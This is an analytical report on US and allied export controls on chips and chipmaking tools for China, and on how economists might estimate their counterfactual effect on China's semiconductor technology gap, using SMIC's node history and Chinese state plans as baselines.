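# Estimating the counterfactual effect of US export controls on China's chip technology gap

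## What the controls restrict and how the gap is measured

Since 2018 the United States has used export controls to keep China from obtaining advanced semiconductors and the equipment that makes them. Companies need a government licence to sell controlled products to certain buyers or countries, and the government usually refuses licences for the most sensitive products. The Netherlands and Japan, home to the other leading makers of chipmaking equipment, have added their own rules. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) recounts that US policymakers have wanted both to limit the chips and AI computing that China can obtain and to slow the growth of a competitive Chinese chip industry.

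Chinese chipmakers trail the best in the world, but it is harder to determine how much of that gap the controls have caused. China was already behind before 2018, and it was already trying to catch up. A 2014 national policy set the goal of a world-leading industry in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030. Nobody can observe how that plan would have gone without the controls (the counterfactual), so analysts have to estimate it. To do that, they need to know what the controls blocked and when, and to specify which gap they mean.

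### How a logic chip is made

Logic chips carry out calculations and memory chips store data. Both start as wafers, discs of silicon that measure 300 millimetres across in modern factories. The factory, or fab, builds circuits on the wafer one layer at a time. For each layer, machines deposit a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical and project a pattern onto the coating. A developer solution then washes away part of the coating, and an etching machine removes the exposed film. After dozens of rounds, the wafer is full of identical circuits, which the fab or a contractor tests, saws into separate chips (dies) and packages. Many chip companies, including Nvidia, only design chips and pay a contract manufacturer, or foundry, to make them. The largest foundry is TSMC in Taiwan, and the largest in China is SMIC.

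Lithography, the step that projects the pattern, largely determines how small the features can be. In *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a paper that argues for tighter controls, Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, count more than 80 lithography steps in a modern 7nm chip. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres and sharpen it with a layer of water between lens and wafer. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres and cost $150–400 million each. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines and ships about 90 percent of immersion DUV machines. A fab without EUV can still get finer features out of immersion DUV by multi-patterning, or printing one layer in several exposures, but this costs more and causes more defects.

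A node class is a generation of logic manufacturing, such as 7nm-class or 5nm-class. A smaller number means more transistors in the same area, but no part of a 7nm-class chip need measure seven nanometres. Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work, and it is usually poor when a new process starts. The ramp is the rise from the first working chips to high-volume production, which can take years. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies placed beside the processor so that data reaches it fast enough. AI processors need HBM, so a country that can make good logic dies but cannot get HBM still has trouble making AI processors.

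### The controls in order

Some of the controls apply to chips and others to the tools that make chips. A ban on selling Nvidia processors to China leaves Chinese buyers with less computing power, but Chinese fabs can still run their machines as before and may gain customers. Only the controls on tools, and on the parts, software and servicing that keep tools running, directly limit what China can manufacture. Many US rules contain both kinds of control, so the two are easy to confuse.

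In 2018 SMIC ordered an EUV machine from ASML. The US government pressed the Dutch government to stop the sale, and in 2019 the Dutch let ASML's export licence lapse. Since then, no Chinese customer has received an EUV machine for production. This is probably the most important tool control for the most advanced logic chips.

The next two steps concerned chips. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, on its Entity List, which bars suppliers from exporting controlled items to listed organisations without a licence. Huawei lost many American components, but it designed its own processors, and TSMC could still make them in Taiwan. In 2020 the department ended this by widening the foreign direct product rule, which applies US controls to goods made abroad with American technology. According to the Congressional Research Service, the change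 extended US controls to any firm that used US technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei. Every leading foundry uses American equipment, including TSMC, which stopped supplying Huawei that September, when it had just begun to make 5nm-class phone processors for the company.

The US Commerce Department added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020. Its policy was to generally deny licences for items needed only to make chips at 10nm or below, and to review applications for all other items case by case. SMIC could therefore still buy a lot of equipment, including tools that can make both older and newer chips.

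The October 2022 rules were the first to apply to China as a whole. They stopped sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the leading AI processors. They also required licences for American equipment bound for any Chinese fab that made logic chips at roughly the 14nm class or finer, or memory chips beyond set thresholds, and barred Americans from supporting such fabs without permission. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers remained largely free to sell to China.

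The three governments spent much of 2023 closing that difference. They reportedly reached an informal agreement in January, and Japan then put a range of chipmaking equipment under licence. From September the Dutch government required licences for ASML's more capable immersion DUV machines, the NXT:2000i and later models. In October Washington went further by itself and began to restrict two older immersion models, the 1970i and 1980i, arguing that they contain American parts, according to XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*, a reposted Reuters report. The Dutch government took over licensing for those two models in September 2024 (ASML, 2024). Chinese fabs stocked up on equipment in the months before each deadline.

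The October 2023 update also tightened the chip controls. Nvidia had responded to the 2022 rules with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 for China with slower links to other processors. The A800's links ran at 400 gigabytes a second, against 600 for the A100. The new thresholds were based on a chip's total processing performance and its performance density, and they covered both the A800 and the H800. Nvidia then designed another set of chips for China, including the H20.

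In December 2024 the department extended the controls to HBM, restricting Chinese firms' imports of the memory their AI processors needed. The same package applied the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking tools, added 140 Chinese entities to the Entity List, and restricted equipment and software that help a fab use DUV machines for multi-patterning. CXMT, the firm leading China's effort to make its own HBM, stayed off the list, and the Congressional Research Service noted in September 2025 that CXMT could still buy American equipment.

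Policy moved in both directions in 2025, mostly on chips and software:

- In January the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme meant partly to stop Chinese firms from reaching advanced chips through third countries. The Trump administration rescinded it.
- The new administration told Nvidia to seek licences for the H20, then approved sales in August on condition that the US government receive 15 percent of the proceeds.
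- It imposed a licence requirement on chip-design software and lifted it in July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets.
- It withdrew the standing permission under which the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix had brought equipment into their Chinese fabs, with effect from the end of the year.

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* (2026) concludes that none of this substantively updated the rules on chips or tools.

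A more substantial rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster summarises its main parts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres anywhere now need a licence for advanced chips if they supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Exporting these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand also requires a licence, with an exception for American companies. Foundries face stricter checks before they may treat a chip from an unapproved designer as exempt from the controls. The first two provisions limit access to computing power, and the third makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made abroad.

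### The MATCH Act in December 2026

Congress is close to tightening the tool controls by statute. Members introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in the House on 2 April 2026, and the Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes the original bill as a ban on exports of DUV lithography systems to all of China. The bill would give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent rules, after which Washington would apply the foreign direct product rule to their companies. It would also write existing tool controls into law, so no later president could trade them away. In ChinaTalk's reading, the bill covers any advanced Chinese fab and names SMIC, CXMT and the flash-memory maker YMTC.

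Servicing may matter more than sales. American toolmakers are barred from maintaining equipment in advanced Chinese fabs, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still do so, with full-time staff on site to calibrate machines and swap parts. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect the machines to stop working within a year if that support ends. ChinaTalk itself is more doubtful, because most of the engineers are Chinese and would stay behind, though it sees no ready substitute if the lithography machines fail. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, negotiators have since softened a proposed ban on servicing restricted machines, so that toolmakers would instead need American permission.

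As of 5 December 2026 the Act is not law. Its backers want to attach it and two bills on chips to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. One of the two chip bills would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class processors to China for at least 18 months, and the other would require tracking of advanced chips shipped abroad. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave what Faisal describes as the last approval the three measures needed. Two days later, 葉 (2026) reported in the Taiwanese article *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* that Congress was aiming for a final vote before the year-end recess. European governments object. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026).

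The evidence so far comes from a period when Chinese fabs could buy many immersion DUV machines and have ASML service them, so it is of limited use for estimating the effect of a full cut-off of tools and servicing.

### Three measures of the gap

People who say that China is "five years behind" in chips are using one of several measures, the number of years between the world's leading fab reaching a node class and a Chinese fab reaching it. TSMC began volume production of 7nm-class chips in 2018 and SMIC sold them in 2022, a gap of four years. The gap depends on what counts as reaching a node class, since a first sale can come well before the end of the production ramp. It also depends on the date of comparison. The four-year figure is for 2022, and if SMIC had made no further progress, its best chips in 2026 would have matched what TSMC was making eight years earlier.

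The second measure is volume, meaning how many wafers or working chips of a given class Chinese fabs produce compared with fabs elsewhere. The American Enterprise Institute paper puts China's current output at 1–2 percent of the capacity of the US-led chip industry, a much wider gap than a lag of a few years suggests. Sales by Chinese companies are a poor proxy for this measure, since most of the AI processors that Huawei shipped in 2025 contained dies from TSMC.

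Cost per working chip is the third:

cost per working chip = cost of a processed wafer ÷ (chips per wafer × yield)

The cost of each good chip is the cost of a processed wafer divided by the number of good chips on it, so a fab that gets half as many good chips per wafer as a rival pays twice as much for each one, even if both pay the same for machines, wages and materials.

The three can move in different directions. Suppose the world's leading fab reached generation A in year 0 and the finer generation B in year 2. A Chinese fab processes 10,000 wafers a month, with 100 chips on each. In year 5 it makes generation A at a yield of 50 percent and a cost of $10,000 a wafer. In year 6 it switches every line to generation B, where a wafer costs $15,000 and 25 percent of the chips work. In year 7 it introduces nothing new, but yield returns to 50 percent. Foreign output and costs stay the same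 throughout.

| | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation in production | A | B | B |
| Years behind the leading fab | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Working chips a month | 500,000 | 250,000 | 500,000 |
| Cost per working chip | $200 | $600 | $300 |

Between years 5 and 6, the fab's lag behind the leader shrinks by a year, but its output halves and its cost per chip triples. Over the next year, the lag grows, but output doubles and cost per chip halves. An analyst who looked only at node classes would judge year 6 better than year 7, while a customer waiting for chips would prefer year 7.

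The table also doesn't show that 250,000 generation B chips can do more than 250,000 generation A chips. For this reason, analysts often convert counts of AI processors into total computing power, which depends on design quality and HBM supply as well as fab performance.

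## What the effect of the controls means and why it is hard to isolate

The effect of the controls is the gap that exists on a given date minus the gap that would have existed on the same date without them:

effect of the controls = observed gap − gap without controls

A positive number means that the controls left China further behind than it would have been without them, and a negative number means that they helped it catch up. Economists define the effect of any policy by this comparison. Abadie (2020) points out in *Using Synthetic Controls* that a policy's effect can change from year to year, so an estimate needs a date.

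Suppose, using invented numbers, that China trailed by four years in 2019 and trails by six years now. A before-and-after comparison gives an effect of +2 years. But if China would have narrowed the gap to three years without the controls, the effect is +3, and the comparison misses a third of it. If the gap would have grown to seven years without them, the effect is −1, and the controls helped China even though it fell further behind. The before-and-after comparison is right only if the gap would have stayed at four years without the controls.

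### The parts of the change

Several factors affect the gap at once. If the effect in the example is +3, the gap's increase from four years to six might break down as follows.

| Part | Change in the gap (years, invented) |
|---|---|
| Movement of the frontier: seven more years of progress by the leading fab | +7 |
| Baseline catch-up: progress Chinese firms would have made on their earlier course | −7 |
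| Other causes, such as subsidies planned before the controls and the global chip cycle | −1 |
| Denial effect: progress lost for want of foreign tools, chips, software or services | +5 |
| Substitution effect: progress gained because the controls pushed buyers, firms and the state towards domestic supply | −2 |
| Total | +2 |

Frontier progress adds seven years to the gap because a Chinese industry that stood still from 2019 to 2026 would fall one year further behind each year. Frontier progress, baseline catch-up and the other causes together reduce the gap from four years to a counterfactual three. The controls add a net three years to that, a denial effect of five years less a substitution effect of two.

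A denial effect of ten years and a substitution effect of seven would give the same +3. People can therefore agree on the size of the gap and still disagree about what the controls did. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has published quite different assessments. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls mainly sped up the use of Chinese equipment and products. In *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, Gregory Allen concludes that the controls both helped and hindered Chinese firms, in different ways and at different times, and that a stronger desire for domestic tools does not by itself produce them.

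The controls may also have changed how fast the frontier moves, and any such change is part of their effect. ITIF, another Washington think tank, warns that American chip firms shut out of China would earn less and so spend less on research, which would slow the frontier and narrow the gap. The controls could also have sped up the frontier. In AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), Christopher Miller argues that Western firms would probably have invested less if SMIC had become a major producer of advanced chips, because they would have expected lower profits.

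### Which controls?

An estimate must also specify which controls it removes. Removing only the October 2022 rules would let Chinese fabs keep their access to American tools and engineers for making advanced logic and memory. American Affairs recounts that those rules forced Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, the leading American toolmakers, to pull their American staff out of SMIC, YMTC and CXMT. Without the rules, those staff would have stayed, and Nvidia would have kept selling its best processors in China. But SMIC would still have no EUV machine, because the Dutch licence lapsed in 2019. It would also still be on the Entity List, and TSMC still could not make Huawei's chips.

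A broader counterfactual also removes the 2019 block on EUV machines. Miller thinks that SMIC would have received its first machine that year and probably bought many more, and that the Chinese government would have put in more money. In that scenario, SMIC becomes a larger producer of advanced AI chips than Samsung, Intel or any other company except TSMC. Compared with that path, the controls have set China back a great deal. The October 2022 rules alone had a much smaller effect, because SMIC could not have followed that path without EUV.

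An analyst also cannot estimate the effect of each rule separately and add up the results. If the United States had never restricted Huawei, Huawei would probably have kept ordering its best processors from TSMC, and SMIC would have lacked a large customer for its most advanced process. The effect of giving SMIC access to EUV machines therefore depends on whether it also has Huawei's orders.

The choice of rules matters just as much for chips. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) compares the computing power of Nvidia's best data-centre processors with that of the best ones it could export under different rules. The largest gap is 3.54-fold under the 2022 rules and 23.6-fold under the 2025 rules, but it falls back to 3.54-fold when the calculation includes the December 2025 agreement to export Nvidia's H200. These figures assume that the controls work and that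 nobody outside their reach sells a comparable chip.

Lifting a control today would not recreate the world in which it never existed. Brookings' *Ball game's over* reports that Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to ten Chinese companies, but that Nvidia had sold them none by mid-May 2026 because Beijing objected. Years of restrictions had changed what the Chinese government wanted its companies to buy. The response to relaxing a control is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened if it had never been imposed.

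### Obstacles to isolating the effect

A drug trial can average over thousands of patients, but China is a single case, and no other country has tried to build an advanced chip industry on this scale that could serve as a comparison. Suppose that yield on a new SMIC process disappoints for two years. The cause might be a shortage of American inspection tools or a bad decision by SMIC's engineers, and there is no otherwise identical company with unrestricted access to tools to compare it with. Abadie notes that when a policy affects a single country, a small effect is indistinguishable from the country's other fluctuations.

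Washington also aimed at the firms and tools that mattered most. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, found that before the companies in their sample were added to the Entity List, they had about five times the average revenue of unlisted Chinese companies. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) finds a similar pattern in patents, with US policy more likely to affect technology fields where the United States was strong or China had come close.

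This selection can bias an estimate either way. If officials restricted the fields in which China was advancing fastest, those fields would probably have stayed ahead of the others without the controls, and a comparison with unrestricted fields understates the harm. For lithography, the bias may run in the opposite direction. CSIS cites an analysis by Bernstein Research, an equity research firm, in which the complexity of a chip segment and its market predicts Chinese progress better than export controls do. Lithography machines are extraordinarily complex, and Chinese toolmakers would probably have struggled with them even without the controls. Attributing the whole difference between lithography and simpler tools to the controls therefore overstates the harm.

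Chinese firms bought equipment ahead of the controls. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, told investors that Chinese fabs would probably soon buy less because they were struggling to absorb what they already had. A machine that a fab bought in 2023 for fear of a later ban can still be adding capacity in 2026, so output in the first years of a ban understates the eventual denial effect. Stockpiling also distorts the figures from before the controls. *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2023) shows that Korean imports of Japanese photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography, jumped in July 2019, the same month Japan announced controls on three chip chemicals bound for South Korea.

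Some companies reacted before any significant rule applied to them. YMTC began to remove American suppliers in 2019, which took more than 800 people working full-time at the company and its suppliers. To account for anticipation, Abadie recommends dating the policy from before the first reactions. For YMTC that probably means 2018, when the US government barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms firm, and alarmed the rest of the industry. An analyst who dates the controls from October 2022 treats three years of YMTC's response as something the company would have done without them.

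The controls did not fully cut off China's access to foreign chip technology. According to AI Frontiers, a shell company bought more than two million chips from TSMC for Huawei before the supply ended in 2024. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that China also made up for lost American technology by legally buying more lithography machines from ASML, until the Dutch government intervened. The record can therefore show at most the effect of the controls as governments wrote and enforced them, not the effect that controls without gaps would have had.

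Because the rules also tightened in stages, no single date separates the period before the controls from the period after. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) tracks weekly activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, around four American policy dates. One is 9 August 2022, when the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes American chipmaking, became law, and the next is 7 October 2022, when the new export controls came out. Programmers can react within a week, but a fab takes years to build and equip, so nobody could tell from its output in 2025 which of two policies eight weeks apart had changed it.

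The controls also affected Chinese firms that were not listed. Crosignani and colleagues found that after the US government listed a Chinese firm, its American suppliers became more likely to drop their other Chinese customers, which is consistent with suppliers fearing that those customers might pass the goods on. The listed firms found new suppliers inside China. An unlisted fab may therefore lose its American supplier while an unlisted Chinese toolmaker gains SMIC, a listed firm, as a customer. Comparing SMIC with the fab would understate the effect of the controls, and using the toolmaker instead would overstate it.

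Makioka and Zhang ran into the same difficulty in the Japanese case. Exports to South Korea of hydrogen fluoride, which fabs use to etch and clean wafers, fell by 88 percent, but exports to the United States rose by 95 percent. American purchases were no longer a guide to what Korean purchases would have been without the controls, so the economists repeated their estimates without the main alternative destinations.

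Chinese state support for chipmaking responded to the controls but also predates them. The $47.5 billion chip fund China announced in May 2024 looks like a response to the rules of the previous two years. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* notes that it was also the third round of state-led investment in a decade, and a 2015 government roadmap had already called for Chinese immersion DUV machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. Progress funded by money Beijing would have raised without the controls belongs in the counterfactual, while progress funded by money it raised because of them is a substitution effect.

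A wrong guess about these subsidies can distort the estimate for years, because chipmakers lower their costs as they gain experience. In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024) consider this effect, known as learning-by-doing, potentially significant in the industry. A subsidy that lets a fab run more wafers this year may therefore make next year's wafers cheaper.

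Because many causes act at once, the same figures can support more than one explanation. CSIS collected data on research spending by the eight largest publicly traded Chinese toolmakers and found that it grew very fast both before and after the controls, with some slowing after 2021. Perhaps the early controls made Chinese customers more interested in domestic tools while still letting toolmakers buy American parts and advice, and the 2022 and 2023 rules then cut off that help. Or perhaps Chinese fabs were stockpiling so many foreign machines that they temporarily needed fewer domestic ones. The first would be a denial effect and might last, while the second should be temporary. Allen finds both explanations plausible and does not think the data are enough to decide between them.

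Even the observed gap has become harder to measure. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* reports that foreign suppliers now have a smaller presence in China and can no longer follow its chip industry as closely.

### How each research design fills in the missing path

Trend extrapolation assumes that the trend from before the controls would have continued without them. If Chinese fabs were closing the gap by three months a year until 2019, the analyst assumes that they would have kept that pace and that nothing else would have changed it. Abadie considers this kind of single-country analysis effective for large, short-term effects but less dependable over longer periods, when other shocks affect the outcome. In chipmaking, progress at one node class is also a poor predictor of progress at the next. A fab that has reached the limit of a single DUV exposure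 must either buy EUV machines or turn to multi-patterning, and its earlier record is little help in predicting how well it will manage either.

A comparison-group study compares firms or products that the controls restricted with ones they did not. The usual method, difference-in-differences, compares changes in the two groups over the same period. In their version, Albertson and colleagues assume that firms did not react in advance, that the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends once known differences are accounted for, and that every kind of restricted firm has unrestricted counterparts. The last assumption is a problem for SMIC, since no unlisted Chinese foundry matches it in size and technology.

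Good comparison groups are occasionally available. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a 2007 US rule on exports with military uses. A draft covered 77 product categories, and officials dropped 18 of them after public comments, so the economists could compare Chinese importers of the restricted products with importers of the dropped ones. The comparison is imperfect because officials considered military usefulness, how much the United States exported and whether other countries sold the same thing when choosing which categories to drop. EUV has no similar comparison group, since the block covered every Chinese fab.

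A comparison of firms also measures something narrower than the effect on the national gap. If SMIC loses an order to an unlisted Chinese fab that can do the job equally well, the controls have hurt SMIC but have not set China back. If Beijing responds by subsidising every chip firm equally, the comparison does not capture the subsidy, even though it may be a large part of the substitution effect.

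Synthetic control replaces the single comparison country with a weighted average of several. The analyst gathers countries that the policy did not affect and gives each a weight between zero and one, so that the weights add up to one. An algorithm chooses the weights that make the average resemble the affected country as closely as possible before the policy. Afterwards the average stands in for the missing path:

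estimated effect = observed outcome − (weight 1 × outcome in country 1 + weight 2 × outcome in country 2 + …)

Abadie's running example is the effect of the 1990 reunification on West German income per head. The synthetic West Germany is a weighted average of Austria (42 percent), the United States (22 percent), Japan (16 percent), Switzerland (11 percent) and the Netherlands (9 percent). As a check, the analyst can pretend that reunification happened in 1980. The synthetic West Germany still tracks the real one through the 1980s and diverges only around 1990, which suggests that the method is detecting the effect of reunification. *Assessing the Impact of WTO Accession on China's Economic Growth* applies the same method to China, building a "synthetic China" from other economies to estimate how joining the World Trade Organization affected its growth.

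A synthetic Chinese chip industry would be much harder to build. Few countries make advanced logic chips, and a weighted average cannot lie outside the range of the values being averaged. Suppose that China's chip output grew by 15 percent a year before the controls and no other country's grew by more than 8 percent. No weighting of the other countries could then reproduce China's growth.

The controls also affected the countries that do make advanced chips. Allen argues that the advanced tools China could not buy went instead to the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Europe. Comparing China with an average of those places would therefore include their gains from the controls and overstate the harm to China.

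There is also little data to work with. Abadie stresses that synthetic control needs a long record before the policy, but a new node class arrives only every two or three years, so a decade gives four or five points to match. Shi, Xi and Xie (2025) caution about using the method on nonstationary series, which have no stable average to return to, and chip output is probably nonstationary. Makioka and Zhang could use synthetic control for the Japanese chemicals because monthly trade statistics cover thousands of products and many destinations, but there are no comparable data for a whole country's technology gap.

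An engineering or scenario model estimates the counterfactual path from assumptions about how many EUV machines SMIC would have bought, how many wafers each would have processed and how quickly yield would have risen. It is probably the only design that is much use for studying the 2019 block, because Chinese fabs have no record with EUV to extrapolate. Miller's scenario, in which SMIC passes Samsung and Intel, is an informal version. That outcome requires SMIC to have learned to run the machines well, which buying them does not guarantee.

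Such models can also mispredict how firms respond when they can't get a tool. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked*, write that Huawei is close to producing advanced AI chips by the millions using older DUV machines. A model that assumed such chips require EUV would have greatly overestimated the denial effect.

Economists sometimes estimate a model's behavioural assumptions from data instead of choosing them. Miao (2024), in *Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions*, does this for foundries that advance step by step under the risk of trade disruption. Zhuo and Tiew, in *Industrial Policy, Location Choice, and Firm Performance in High-Tech Manufacturing*, use foundry orders and investments from 2004 to 2015, before most of the recent policies. They argue that policies have since changed too quickly for event studies to separate their effects.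 Their model can simulate US export controls alone, Chinese tax subsidies alone, both, or neither, but the results concern TSMC's profits, not China's technology gap. A similar model of the gap could in principle separate the effect of the controls from that of the subsidies, if chipmakers still respond to costs and competitors as they did a decade ago.

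## Baselines from earlier trends, company plans and comparable industries

All of these methods need a baseline, the path that Chinese chipmaking would have followed without the controls. An analyst can extend China's earlier record, assume that Chinese companies and officials would have carried out their plans, or use the history of other industries and earlier export controls. The resulting baselines differ by several years, but an analyst can test some of them against the period before 2018.

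### SMIC's record before the controls

SMIC is the obvious company to extrapolate from, because it was China's most advanced logic foundry for most of the two decades before the controls. The table compares when SMIC reached four node classes with when TSMC says it reached them.

| Node class | TSMC | SMIC | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65nm | Passed product certification in 2006 | Able to produce by July 2008 | About 2 years |
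| 40nm | Volume production in 2008 | On offer by early 2011 | Up to 3 years |
| 28nm | Volume supply in 2011 | About 2014 | About 3 years |
| 16nm/14nm | Risk production in November 2013 | Volume production in 2019 | Under 6 years |

These dates mark different stages of production. SMIC's 65nm date comes from *Export Controls* (2008), a review by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, and refers to what the company was able to make. SMIC was still ramping up the process when it reported its 2010 results. The 28nm lag is an estimate by the trade publication Electronics360. At 14nm, the mismatch makes SMIC look slower than it was. TSMC's date is for risk production, the early runs before a process is fully proven, while SMIC's is for the start of volume production, as reported in AnandTech's *SMIC Begins Volume Production of 14 nm FinFET Chips*. Volume production usually follows risk production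 by a year or more, so the like-for-like lag is probably four or five years.

SMIC's lag behind TSMC in launching new nodes grew from about two years at 65nm to four or five at 14nm. If the lag had kept growing, SMIC would now be reaching new node classes six or seven years after TSMC. If 14nm was an unusually difficult step, the lag might have returned to three years.

The spread is much wider when an analyst extrapolates the lag on a given date. VerWey (2019), in *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy*, put SMIC five to six years behind the leading edge, based on the processes SMIC was running in 2017. The next table extrapolates to 2026 along a straight line from an earlier estimate to the midpoint of VerWey's, 5.5 years. The figures for 1986 and 2002 come from GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), and where a source gives a range, the table uses its midpoint.

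| Starting year | Lag in that year (years) | Change per year up to 2017 | Lag in 2026 on the same trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 8.5 | −0.10 | 4.6 |
| 2002 | 2 | +0.23 | 7.6 |
| 2008 | 1.5 | +0.44 | 9.5 |
| 2014 | 3 | +0.83 | 13 |

Starting the trend line in 2014 instead of 1986 adds more than eight years to the projected lag. The 2014 line is the least credible because it begins just after one SMIC launch and stops before the next, and any such line will slope steeply upwards. SMIC was about three years behind when it reached 28nm. It was still at 28nm in 2017, so its lag had grown by about a year every year because it had launched nothing new. By early 2019 its best process was one that TSMC had introduced eight years before. The 14nm launch then cut the lag to four or five years.

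Extrapolating from long trends can also give wrong forecasts. Between 1986 and 2002 the lag fell from about 8.5 years to 2, an average of 0.4 years per year. Anyone who extended that trend in 2002 would have expected China to catch up in about 2007. When GAO looked again in 2008, China's best fab was making 65nm chips, still a generation behind the 45nm chips made in American fabs.

One reason is that foreign companies did much of the early catching up. GAO attributed it directly to European, Japanese and American chipmakers operating in China. Of the country's eight newest major fabs in 2002, five were joint ventures and three belonged entirely to foreign companies. One of the joint ventures, between the Chinese firm Huahong and Japan's NEC, copied the layout of an existing plant and employed mostly Japanese engineers. SMIC also had outside help, licensing a 45nm process from IBM in 2007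 and working on 14nm with Huawei, the American chip designer Qualcomm and the Belgian research centre Imec. Such help would probably have been harder to find at 7nm and below, where only a few companies had a process to share and all of them were SMIC's competitors or potential competitors.

Export controls also applied in the earlier period. GAO found that American officials aimed to keep China at least two generations behind, which then meant three to four years. They had little success, because they approved most licences and the other governments in the relevant export control group saw no reason for concern. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* describes the approach as a sliding scale that let China buy better equipment as the frontier moved, but with a delay of several years. An estimate of the effect of the controls since 2018 should include this older policy in the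 baseline. The older policy might have mattered more once SMIC wanted EUV machines.

The simplest baseline is a constant lag. ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024) quotes Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights, who said that Chinese companies were two generations behind in 2024, as they had been five and ten years earlier. At two to three years a generation, that is a lag of four to six years, which roughly matches SMIC's at 14nm. Only the two earlier observations can support a baseline, since the 2024 one comes from after the controls.

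### What SMIC ordered and what Beijing planned

SMIC's order for an EUV machine is good evidence that it meant to follow TSMC to 7nm and beyond. The machine cost $120 million (DutchNews, *Chip machinery maker ASML wins first order from China*, 2018), and SMIC expected delivery by early 2019 (CDRinfo, *Chinese Chipmaker SMIC Orders $120m EUV System*, 2018). In February 2019, SMIC was developing a 10nm process and a 7nm process that used EUV (De Maesschalck, *SMIC close to kicking off 14nm volume production*, 2019).

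SMIC had ordered one EUV machine, while TSMC had ordered eight, Samsung six and Intel three. Engineers can learn and develop a process on one machine, but one is not enough for production on TSMC's scale. The order supports a baseline in which SMIC starts learning to use EUV in 2019. It does not show how many machines SMIC would have bought later or what it could have made with them.

SMIC carried out its near-term plans fairly well. It expected to start volume production at 14nm in the first half of 2019, and the process began to bring in revenue in the fourth quarter. For 2020 it planned capacity of 15,000 wafers a month for chips with FinFETs, the upright transistors that foundries use at about 14nm and below, and it reported reaching that target. These plans were modest compared with TSMC's total capacity, which VerWey puts at more than a million wafers a month across all processes.

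The government's plans have a much worse record. By 1985 state-owned factories had imported 24 second-hand production lines, but only one factory met its targets, as VerWey recounts in a companion paper on the history of Chinese chip policy. Project 908, a state programme of the 1990s, took eight years to get from idea to production, by which time its chips were out of date. Project 909, which produced the Huahong venture with NEC, started on time but lost 700 million yuan in one year when memory prices fell. The Hoover Institution (2023) judges that the state-led projects of 1990 to 2014 fell far short.

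The 2014 policy came with far more money, calling for $150 billion from central and provincial governments. By 2017 the national fund had secured about $21 billion, and provincial and city funds had raised more than $80 billion, so about two-thirds of the total was in place within three years. A baseline should include this money because it was raised before the controls. It is less clear how much progress the money would have bought. VerWey found that the funds duplicated one another's projects, inflated the value of their investments and often failed to sustain spending long enough to achieve a breakthrough.

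The best-known targets come from Made in China 2025, Beijing's 2015 industrial strategy, which called for China to meet 40 percent of its own demand for chips by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025. In 2024 ITIF expected China to reach about 30 percent by the end of 2025. The controls cannot explain all of that shortfall. By one estimate that VerWey cites, foreign companies still supplied roughly 90 percent of the chips China used in 2018, so the 2020 target was already far out of reach.

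The localisation share, the part of Chinese demand that Chinese suppliers meet, also depends heavily on which suppliers count as Chinese. In 2015 China produced $57.5 billion worth of chips and consumed $175.5 billion worth, a share of about a third. Much of that production came from foreign-owned fabs, and excluding those fabs would make the share much smaller. An estimate that counts them in the baseline but not in the outcome, or the reverse, could show a large effect where there was none.

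A technical roadmap from the same year set goals for manufacturing and for tools. It aimed for Chinese manufacturing to be one to two generations behind the leaders by 2020. At the end of that year SMIC was making 14nm chips and TSMC was making 5nm chips, which put SMIC two or three generations behind, depending on whether the short-lived 10nm class counts. The US had only just added SMIC to the Entity List, and even if an EUV machine had arrived in 2019, SMIC would hardly have been using it for volume production by then, so China would probably have ended up close to this target without the controls too.

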